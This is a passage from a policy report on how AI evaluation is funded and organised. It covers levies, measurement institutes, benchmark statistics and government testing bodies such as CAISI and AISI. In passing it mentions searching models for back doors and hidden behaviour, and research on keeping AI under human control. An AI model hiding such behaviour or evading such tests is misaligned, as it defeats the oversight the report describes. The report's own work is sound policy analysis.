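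Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figure was usually higher. Under the new system they reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research, says that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015.

The researchers made all the changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the rechecks. Rechecking is also easier for smoke than for AI, where evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare with. The trial is good evidence that plants shouldn't choose and pay their own auditors, but it isn't evidence that the money should come from taxes.

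### Levies, joint funding, philanthropy and markets

A law could make developers pay for evaluation without letting them choose the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund of this kind and cite two American precedents. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, gets its money from compulsory fees on those companies and on securities dealers. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay user fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trial results.

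In both cases, the compulsory fees pay for a public body or an official overseer to check the work, not for the original testing. Listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors, and drug companies still pay for their own trials. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by having an administrator independent of the companies and the evaluators collect the fees, assign an evaluator and pay it when it reached agreed milestones, regardless of its findings. Part of the fund would pay for training, proficiency tests and reusable methods, so a levy could finance public goods as well as individual audits. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could sometimes support a large expansion of AI auditing.

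A levy has its own weaknesses. A legislature has to pass it, and the fund would depend on a few rich companies that have a strong interest in keeping it small. Voluntary payments are even less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust to run its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board depends on the company for further contributions.

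Governments and industry can also share the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution. Its research committee and its review committee work independently of the sponsors and of each other. This arrangement probably helps when each side would distrust a study funded only by the other. The institute does research and does not certify cars, so it is a better model for developing AI tests than for auditing a particular AI system.

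Philanthropy and frontier developers already pay for much AI assessment. Donors can act quickly and without anyone's permission, but their grants often support single projects. Adan and colleagues found that such grants had produced some excellent evaluations in Africa, but none of the projects they studied could document having all three of its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Evaluators need all three to follow a model through its updates. The length of a grant probably matters as much as its source, since a two-year government grant would leave the same gap and a ten-year donation might fill it.

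White prefers a private market. After the crash, he wanted regulators to stop giving ratings legal force and to let banks use any adviser, as long as the banks could show that their bonds were safe. He argues that even ratings paid for by issuers might survive if investors could tell which agencies were reliable, because issuers would then want to hire those agencies. In AI, insurers could be good customers for evaluation because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. A market also suits a hospital that wants to test a system on its own records, since the hospital gets most of the benefit.

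But customers can reward reliable evaluators only if they can recognise them, which requires research into which tests predict real failures. Private buyers are reluctant to fund this research because others can use the results without paying. A good private market in audits may therefore depend on public spending on evaluation methods.

### Cost, displacement and political control

Kalkar and colleagues ask how evaluators can be financially independent "without being a taxpayer burden". Their answer is convincing for audits of a company's product. The company profits from the product and knows more than anyone else about its risks, but may spend too little on understanding them. The objection to burdening taxpayers is weaker for evaluation methods, because the government often uses them too. If seven of the 20 hospital groups in the toy example were public, the $2 million study would save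 taxpayers $2.1 million, not counting the benefit to the other 13.

Public money can also displace private money. If a developer would have paid for a study anyway, a government grant for it saves the developer money but produces no new knowledge. Funders can reduce this risk by requiring matching contributions or by choosing questions that companies would rather avoid, such as whether a benchmark on which they all score well measures what it is meant to. It is unclear how large this effect is in AI evaluation.

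Public programmes may also compete with private ones for staff. Esposito and Zhang argue that experts who can write hard questions take years to train, and that money alone cannot speed this up. If they are right, a sudden increase in grants would at first mainly raise these experts' pay or draw them away from other employers. Some moves, such as from a developer to an independent laboratory, would be useful, but the total amount of evaluation would grow slowly until more experts had been trained.

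The fear that the state will steer results is harder to answer. A government that pays for evaluation may also be buying AI systems or promoting its own country's developers. Esposito and Zhang define an institution's independence as independence from the companies it evaluates, so their definition doesn't cover government influence. Kalkar and colleagues consider political pressure, and suggest that the body that approves evaluators may need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. Long grants and several funders would also make it harder for one minister to punish an unwelcome finding.

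Published research is easier to protect from political pressure than a confidential audit. If a government pressed a laboratory to validate a weak test, other researchers could repeat the study and show that it was wrong. Nobody could do that with a confidential audit, so the pressure might go unnoticed for years.

### Methods and training versus individual audits

These arguments lead to different answers about who should pay for different kinds of work.

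| What the money buys | Who benefits most | Who should usually pay |
|---|---|---|
| Research on test methods | Everyone who uses or regulates AI | Taxpayers, alone or with industry |
| Training for evaluators | Trainees, their employers and the public | Taxpayers, with conditions |
| An audit of a developer's system | The developer, its customers and people at risk from the system | Developers, through a compulsory pool |
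| A test of a system in one organisation's own work | That organisation | That organisation |

The case for publicly funding training is less clear than the case for funding methods, because a skill belongs to the person who has it. If the premiums in micro1's data are typical, trainees can expect to recover much of the value of their training through higher pay. Employers still have a reason to train too few people, since a developer can hire them away as soon as they are useful. A government that subsidised training without conditions could end up training staff for the companies it wanted to check, so it has good reason to ask for something in return, such as a period of public service.

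Paying for routine audits out of taxes would relieve developers of an ordinary cost of selling their products. It could also leave too little money for research into whether audit methods work, because that research is easier to postpone than an audit with a deadline. However, a government should pay to test the systems it uses, and it may have to pay to test freely downloadable models whose developers are abroad and cannot be charged a levy.

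## Measurement laboratories and the validity of AI tests

A national measurement institute is a public laboratory that maintains a country's measurement standards, so that a kilogram in one factory is the same as a kilogram in another. Britain's is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), founded in 1900, and America's is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both now study how to test AI, a kind of research that private buyers have little reason to pay for.

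### From weighing flour to testing AI

Suppose a miller sells flour in one-kilogram bags. A technician checks the miller's scale against a set of weights, a calibration laboratory checks those weights against more accurate ones, and so on up to the national standard. This chain of comparisons is called traceability. Each comparison adds some uncertainty, so a careful result includes it, such as 1,000 grams plus or minus 2. Institutes also take turns measuring the same object. If their results differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one of them has overlooked a source of error.

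NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* (metrology is the science of measurement) argues that the same methods can give people justified confidence in AI. The table applies these methods to a hospital AI system that summarises patients' notes.

| Method | Weighing flour | Testing the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the quantity | Mass in kilograms | Share of summaries with a mistake that could change treatment |
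| Reference material | A weight of known mass | Notes in which doctors have marked every fact a summary must keep |
| Uncertainty | Plus or minus 2 grams | A range around the measured share |
| Traceability | Comparisons leading up to the national standard | Checks of an automatic grader against human graders, and of those graders against a panel of doctors |
| Comparison between laboratories | Several laboratories weigh one object | Several laboratories test one version of the system on the same notes |

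The traceability row is the weakest. The miller's chain ends at the definition of the kilogram, while the hospital's ends at a panel of doctors, who may disagree. Many qualities that people want from AI, such as helpfulness and fairness, have no agreed unit either, so a score of 60 need not mean twice as much of the quality as a score of 30. In an undated draft on AI measurement, NIST says it does not believe a single meaningful measure of all AI is possible. It plans to develop evaluations for the uses where the need is greatest.

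A developer can also update a model overnight, whereas a good steel weight keeps nearly the same mass for years. Kalkar and colleagues want the record of each finding to list the model version tested, the tools connected to it, its permitted uses, its users and anything the evaluator left out. Such a record would be much like a calibration certificate, but it might be out of date within weeks.

Finally, test questions can leak into a model's training data, whereas a weight can be reused without spoiling it. Suppose a model would get 75% of fresh questions right, but 40 of the 200 questions in a test have leaked and it gets all of those right. If it also gets 120 of the other 160 right, it scores 80%. A longer test with the same proportion of leaked questions would still overstate the model's ability by five points.

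### How precise is a score of 80%?

Now suppose that nothing has leaked, and a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly. The evaluator wants to know how it would do on all questions of this kind. If the 200 are an independent random sample of such questions, the standard error, which is the typical gap between the sample's score and the true figure, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028,

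or about 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 5.5 points, from 74.5% to 85.5%. If evaluators built intervals this way many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure.

The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions, or 800. Halving it again would take 3,200.

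Related questions make the interval wider. Suppose the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, with each group about a different patient. A model that misreads a patient's notes will probably get several questions about that patient wrong, so five questions about one patient give less information than five about different patients. To correct for this, the evaluator multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the variance triples and the interval grows to plus or minus 9.6 points, making the test as precise as one with 67 independent questions.

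When two models have answered the same questions, an evaluator can compare them by looking at just the questions on which they differed. This can reveal a difference even when the models' intervals overlap, which readers often take to mean that the test cannot separate them. Suppose a second model scores 84% on the same 200 questions, and that only the second model was right on 10 of them and only the first was right on 2. The second model's lead is then 4 points, plus or minus 3.3, so it is probably better. If those numbers were 28 and 20, the lead would still be 4 points, but plus or minus 6.8, and it could easily be due to chance.

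### Two kinds of accuracy

An evaluator may care only about the 200 questions in a test, or may want to generalise from them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced a technical report in February 2026, calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider population of similar questions "generalised accuracy". The two can have the same estimate but very different uncertainties.

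To see why, suppose the model always gets 140 of the 200 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its expected score is 80%. On any one run, luck affects only the 40 unstable questions. They produce a within-question variance (*W*) of 40 × 0.25 / 200 = 0.05. The differences between easy and hard questions produce a between-question variance (*B*) of 0.11. Together these make 0.16, which is the 0.8 × 0.2 in the earlier formula. With *n* questions and *k* attempts at each, the standard errors are:

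- for benchmark accuracy, √(*W*/*nk*);
- for generalised accuracy, √((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*).

| Attempts at each question | 95% interval, benchmark accuracy | 95% interval, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 3.1 points | ± 5.5 points |
| 10 | ± 1.0 points | ± 4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ± 4.6 points |

Repeating the questions eventually removes all doubt about how the model does on this test, but it does little to show how the model would do on other questions, because the test still has only 200. NIST found the same pattern in real data, and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A model that leads a ranking by a small margin may therefore be better only on the questions used for that ranking.

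NIST also demonstrates a method that other fields use widely but few AI evaluators do, the generalised linear mixed model. It estimates how able each AI model is and how hard each question is. In its simplest form, if *p* is the chance of a correct answer,

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. The evaluator has only a record of right and wrong answers. Software finds the abilities and the spread of difficulties that make this record most probable, usually assuming that the difficulties follow a bell curve. Averaging an AI model's chance of success over the whole curve gives its generalised accuracy, which also covers questions that nobody has written yet.

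NIST tried this method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The estimates were close to those from simple averaging, but the intervals were narrower. This extra precision depends on the method's assumptions. For example, if a benchmark contains many ordinary questions and a batch of nearly impossible ones, a single bell curve will describe their difficulty badly. NIST says the method provides some ways to check for such problems.

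The method also provides information that an average score does not. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. On another benchmark, the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. When the same question was repeated, the models were more likely to give a different answer if it was a logic question, while their results varied more from one question to the next on the table problems.

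### Why a precise test can still be invalid

The hospital could test its system on 20,000 medical exam questions and get a score of 80%, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. This would measure very well how the system does in exams, but the hospital still wouldn't know how often the system leaves an allergy out of a summary.

Evaluators distinguish between construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and external validity, which is whether its results hold in real conditions. For a hospital that wants an AI system to summarise notes, the exam lacks construct validity because answering questions and summarising notes are different skills. A test made of real notes could still lack external validity if the notes were much tidier than those on the ward. NIST observes that claims about an AI system's abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, often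 do not match what the benchmark measured.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the quality of interest directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts a real outcome. It also warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to choose qualities that a machine can score easily. For example, an automatic grader can count the drug names in a summary much more easily than it can judge whether a tired doctor would misread it.

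To find out whether exam scores predict safe summaries, researchers would need to test several systems, count each one's mistakes on the ward and see whether the systems with higher scores made fewer. The sample size is the number of systems, not the number of questions. With ten systems and a correlation of 0.6 between exam scores and accuracy on the ward, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. Exam scores might therefore predict accuracy very well or not at all, and adding exam questions would hardly help. Researchers would need more systems, which probably means many hospitals working together, and a public laboratory is well placed to organise that.

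### NIST's guidance and its sealed tests

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, and took comments until 31 March. The draft is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems at developers, third-party evaluators and organisations that use AI. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It draws partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models.

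The International Network based its guidance on this draft and took three principles from it. Comparability means scoring every model in the same way, though the prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. External validity means making the test resemble real use. Cost control means choosing the number of questions and attempts so that the results are precise enough for the money spent.

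These principles can conflict. Long, realistic tasks are expensive, so a team with a fixed budget can run fewer of them and gets a wider interval than it would from hundreds of short questions, whose results are less relevant. The Network says it is still an open question whether evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents research on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability deserves separate reporting because two agents can both score 80% when one completes every task four times out of five and the other always completes the same four-fifths of tasks. A user can learn which tasks to avoid giving the second agent, but the first could fail at any task.

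NIST has since moved beyond benchmarks. In August 2026 it released a draft framework for assessing the effects of AI systems in real use, which organisations can adapt to different kinds of system. On 24 November it released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers studies of how much AI improves people's performance. By then NIST was calling its centre CAISSI instead of CAISI.

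In July 2026, NIST also started a voluntary programme that addresses the problem of leaked questions by testing models in a closed environment on data their developers have not seen (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers can submit models, while researchers can contribute new data and a task. In return, NIST tests leading models on the researchers' data and sends them the results.

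This is a good arrangement for a genomics laboratory that has useful data but no staff to run a dozen models. NIST gets new test material from people who know the subject, and the laboratory learns which model suits its work. However, the data stay secret only if developers cannot record the questions while their models answer them. AVERI's test of Gemini dealt with this problem by running inside a sealed computing environment.

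### The UK's Centre for AI Measurement

NPL announced the Centre for AI Measurement on 29 January 2026 and officially launched it on 10 November. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year. If a researcher costs roughly £100,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for about 26 people and nothing else. According to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, the centre is part of an £11 million government fund for AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and showing that they can be trusted.

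The contract gives the centre four tasks:

- to speed up the creation of new tools for testing AI;
- to research good practice and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems;
- to help companies develop and validate assurance products;
- to share knowledge between the assurance industry, measurement scientists and other countries.

The government awarded the contract to NPL without a competition, saying that, for technical reasons, no other supplier could do the work. This is plausible, since the country has only one national measurement institute. But without a rival bid, the contract's targets matter more, and they are modest. Each year NPL must produce at least three research outputs and take part in at least three events. It also has targets of three for joint projects or industry events, and three for training or outreach. NPL could meet all of these without any evaluator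 changing how they test AI. A better target would be the number of evaluators who have adopted one of its methods, or the number of published test results that include an uncertainty.

In September NPL asked evaluators, developers, buyers, researchers and regulators which testing problems they could not solve, what obstacles they faced and where public money would help. The call for evidence closed on 9 October. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that the answers will help determine which problems the centre tackles first. He also notes that the questionnaire had no separate sector category for media, sport or the creative industries, so people in those fields had to select "Other".

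The centre's first priorities therefore depend partly on those answers, but there are some clues. The contract emphasises highly capable systems, while NPL had planned to start its own AI examples with medicine and manufacturing, where it already has customers and experience. In the programme for NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, both short talks by NPL scientists were about measurement protocols, step-by-step procedures that two laboratories could follow to get comparable results. The field has many general frameworks but far fewer such procedures, so protocols would be a sensible place to start.

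NPL's chief executive wants the centre to become an "independent national resource". NPL sells no AI models, so it has less reason than a company to favour one product over another. But the government expects the centre to speed up AI adoption and help firms bring testing tools to market. If NPL helps a firm build a tool and later judges whether the tool works, it will be checking some of its own work. Separate teams for the two jobs would reduce this problem, as they do at the Health Effects Institute.

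NPL acknowledges that measurement institutes have less money and fewer staff than large technology companies, and that their thoroughness can make them slow. It adds that most are unlikely to have in-house experts on how AI affects organisations and society. It expects regulators or specialist bodies to do the routine checking of AI products against set requirements.

### What evaluators have used

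NIST's benchmark draft has the clearest record of use. Within six months, the International Network had made it the main basis for its own guidance, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as the network's first best-practice document. The network's use of the draft shows that government institutes found it useful, but is weaker evidence about private evaluators. It is also not a fully independent endorsement, because the United States belongs to the network.

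Evaluators of frontier models may soon have a stronger reason to use such guidance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to show that their model evaluations have internal validity (the result is not an artefact of how the test was run), external validity and reproducibility, and they need some accepted way to do so.

NIST also released its statistical report quickly. In December 2025, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed among the centre's projects a technical report on estimating uncertainty, and NIST published it two months later. Evaluators can apply the simpler formulas with almost no extra work, because the formulas use only the results for each question. The mixed model takes more skill and is most useful to teams with results from many AI models.

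FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale AI has published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. An agency without chemists could use it immediately, but would still need evidence that a high score indicates a real danger.

NPL's most practical contribution is in facial recognition, an older branch of AI. It supports police forces by testing the systems they use and reporting whether accuracy varies between demographic groups. The methods of physical measurement work well here because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so the tester can build a reference set with known answers and count the errors for each group.

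Conversations with a chatbot are much harder to measure, even for a measurement laboratory. NIST says it is still working on capturing measurement uncertainty in its ARIA scores. Until it does, nobody can say how much the meal planner's score of 6.30 might change if NIST repeated the test.

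## Testing institutes inside government

A testing institute is a government body whose own staff test AI models, often before the public can use them. The staff are civil servants and people on loan from universities, companies or other public bodies. CAISI and AISI both rely on developers to give them access voluntarily.

If a new model might help people make a chemical weapon, a measurement laboratory would work out how to measure that help, a testing institute would test the model and report its findings to the developer, and a regulator could forbid the release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI runs similar tests on AI models, but it has to ask developers for access and cannot set compulsory standards.

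### How CAISI began and what it does

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. California Insider reported that the institute's successor, CAISI, reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026.

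The institute became CAISI in June 2025, under President Trump. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The centre's duties have hardly changed since then. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the same six tasks in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". In short, the centre must:

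- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- compare American AI systems with foreign ones, and search adversaries' systems for back doors and other hidden behaviour;
- help to write guidelines and voluntary standards, and work with other agencies on evaluations;
- represent American interests abroad, including against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

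CAISI therefore promotes American AI while also judging it against foreign rivals. This conflict matters less when the rival's model is free to download, because any laboratory that doubts CAISI's result can test the same model. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Outside laboratories cannot check CAISI's results in this way for an American model that is still unreleased.

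The centre has offices in Washington and in San Francisco, close to several of the developers. In December 2025 it was recruiting software engineers, AI researchers, biologists, security specialists and people who knew how to validate measurements. NIST offered several ways to take part, including federal jobs and guest research posts. By then, the administration had given the centre 17 tasks in its AI Action Plan.

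CAISI has a small budget. For 2026, the explanatory statement behind the spending agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to" $10 million for CAISI and "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which House members sent to the appropriations committees in April, describes the same split. CAISI's maximum of $10 million is about half of one per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget. ABC News puts it at about one-eighth of what AISI receives.

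### Testing AI for other agencies

CAISI also helps the government choose AI systems for its own use. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try tools for chatting, writing code and summarising documents. Under a partnership announced in 2026, CAISI will select and interpret benchmarks for the platform and test models in real federal work, according to MeriTalk. CAISI and GSA will also write checklists for other agencies.

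The arrangement makes it easier to get access to AI systems because the government is a customer. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA has drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys. A company that wanted the contract would have to accept the tests.

The same clause would let the government check for "unsolicited ideological content" as well as bias, truthfulness and safety. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it would score models or whether it would publish the results, so it is unclear whether CAISI's tests will cover political slant, which is much harder to define than a wrong figure in a summary.

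### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It creates a process for the government to test frontier models early, but its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never mentions CAISI. The process has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified way to measure the cyber abilities of AI models.
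2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether its model counts. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

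The order requires the agencies in charge to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. It gives CAISI no formal role, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

It makes sense to involve the NSA because its staff know about attacks that CAISI, whose mandate covers unclassified tests, could not use as test material. But the order's tests cover only cyber abilities, so they do not replace CAISI's work on biology and chemistry. The order also rules out any compulsory licence and provides no new money.

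The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It recommends that the government use federally funded research centres as assessors and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, since publishing them would help attackers and spoil the tests, but it is less clear why the scheme's rules should also be secret.

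The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not released the document or said when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the testing CAISI does.

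### The Great American AI Act

CAISI exists by a commerce secretary's decision, which another secretary could reverse. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of a bill that would establish CAISI in law. Legislators circulate a discussion draft for comment before they formally introduce a bill.

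The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) covers much more than CAISI. It would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models would have to report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days. The bill would also license independent verification organisations, create a testbed programme and fund scholarships. In exchange, it would override, for three years, state laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

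Section 102 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times the present maximum. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. However, CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and verification organisations, up to the cost of its work, and spend them without a further vote. The fees resemble the levy that Kalkar and colleagues propose, except that the money would go to a government body.

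The section gives the director 27 duties. Besides testing models, they include tracking foreign progress in AI, examining weaknesses in the supply of computer chips and listing the occupations for which workers most need training. A new director with a few dozen staff would have to neglect some of these, and the bill does not set priorities among them.

Some of the duties would also make CAISI more like a regulator, because it would license the verification organisations, read their audits and refer problems to the attorney general. But another part of section 102 bars any government from using information a company has given CAISI to regulate the activity that the information concerns. Verification organisations might count as companies, so it is unclear how far CAISI could act on an audit that revealed a problem. Congress would need to settle this before the system could work.

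A narrower bill, also sponsored by Obernolte, moved faster. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously to advance the bill, which would put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

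| | Present position | Committee's bill | Discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce secretary's decision | Law | Law, expiring after three years |
| Money | Up to $10 million in 2026 | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| Specially paid experts | Up to 15 under NIST's existing power | Limited number | No limit |

The draft offers far more money each year, but the centre's legal basis would expire after three years. An experienced researcher might hesitate to leave a secure job to work there.

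### The AI Security Institute

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal power to demand a model from a developer. In 2025 it had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

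The institute recruited some of its senior people from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. People with this background know how developers train models and where a test is likely to go wrong, but they also bring the shared networks and assumptions that worry critics of the evaluation field.

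AISI also funds outside research. Its first round of grants for "systemic safety", the study of how AI affects the institutions and infrastructure around it, offered £4 million for about 20 projects. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control, with grants of up to £1 million. Universities can pursue questions that take years, while the institute's own staff have to keep up with new models. Anthropic was among the Alignment Project's backers, so AISI was raising research money from a company whose models it tests. A separate fund with its own board would keep the testers further from that funding relationship.

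In 2024 AISI also released Inspect, free software for building and running tests of language models. An evaluator writes the tasks and the scoring rule, and Inspect sends the questions to the model and records the answers. Two laboratories that use the same Inspect code can at least be sure they ran the same test.

Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models. Such gaps arise partly because a company may use a model internally for months before release. An institute that sees only the finished product is too late to detect some of the risks.

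### Institutes in universities

Other countries have put some or all of the work outside the civil service. Singapore chose an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI Safety Institute in 2024. The government pays for the centre, whose researchers work at the university.

Canada's institute started in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and it has two branches. CIFAR, a research charity, funds academics to study questions they propose. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on the government's priorities. This division protects the academics' freedom to choose their questions, but it splits a small budget.

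India announced its institute in January 2025 with a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a small central office coordinates projects carried out by universities and other partners. This suits a country with many languages, because a university in Hyderabad is better placed to test a model in Telugu than an office in Delhi. The central office has to make sure the partners' results are comparable.

A university can hire foreign researchers and doctoral students more easily than a ministry can, and its staff expect to publish. It is less suited to handling classified information, and developers may hesitate to send an unreleased model to a campus. But an institute's location doesn't determine what it can do. In the joint tests that Adan and colleagues studied, Singapore's university-based institute helped lead the work and ran models, while Canada's had no documented role in running any. Computing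 power and the government's priorities probably matter more.

### Can governments pay enough?

The main American federal pay scale, the General Schedule, stops at a little under $200,000 a year. In 2025 Anthropic advertised jobs for research engineers at more than $300,000, plus shares in the company. Section 102 would let the commerce secretary pay CAISI's specialists up to the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. That would almost match the bottom of Anthropic's salary range, though the government could not offer shares.

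Higher salaries also mean that a fixed budget pays for fewer people. If overheads add a third to each salary and CAISI spends all of its $10 million on people, it could employ about 38 specialists at $197,000 each but only about 26 at $290,000, with nothing left for computing. A higher pay limit is therefore useful only with a larger budget. With $100 million and the same overheads, CAISI could pay 100 people the higher salary and still have more than $60 million for everything else.

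AISI has shown that an institute can recruit well without matching companies' pay. Its advertised technical salaries in 2025 ran from £65,000 to £145,000, which was high for the civil service but much less than a frontier developer might pay. An institute can attract people in other ways, such as by letting them test several rival companies' models and advise ministers. These opportunities probably appeal most to people who plan to stay for a few years, so an institute should expect high turnover and write down its methods.

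Secondees can fill some of the gaps, since another employer may keep paying them, but they may favour that employer. The discussion draft would require both the head of an agency and any outside fellow working on AI for it to certify that the fellow will not perform inherently governmental functions. A fellow could then help build a test, but a civil servant would have to decide how the government should respond to the result.

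### Dependence on companies' goodwill

A developer that dislikes an institute's questions can stop sending it models. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that Executive Order 14409 will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It adds that the review period, which is at most thirty days, may be too short to find some risks. Thirty days is longer than many private evaluators get, but testers may need much of it to learn how to get the best performance from a new model.

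The main defence of voluntary access is that companies tell testers more when the testers cannot punish them. For this reason, Section 102 keeps what companies share confidential and restricts its use in regulation. As a result, CAISI might learn about a serious danger and be unable to warn the public without the company's consent. A better rule would protect trade secrets while letting CAISI state its conclusion, as Apollo Research can under its agreement with OpenAI.

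Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. An institute can warn a developer of threats it would not otherwise know about, and a good result may reassure customers. But these reasons are weaker when a company expects to do badly, which is when the public most needs the test.

The American government has more power over AI companies than its voluntary agreements suggest. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. FedScoop reports that the government also banned Anthropic's products from its agencies after a dispute with the Pentagon. CAISI doesn't hold these powers, but other parts of the government do, and this may make CAISI's job harder because a company that fears a ban has less reason to be frank with government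 testers, even if the testers would never recommend one.

### Changes of government

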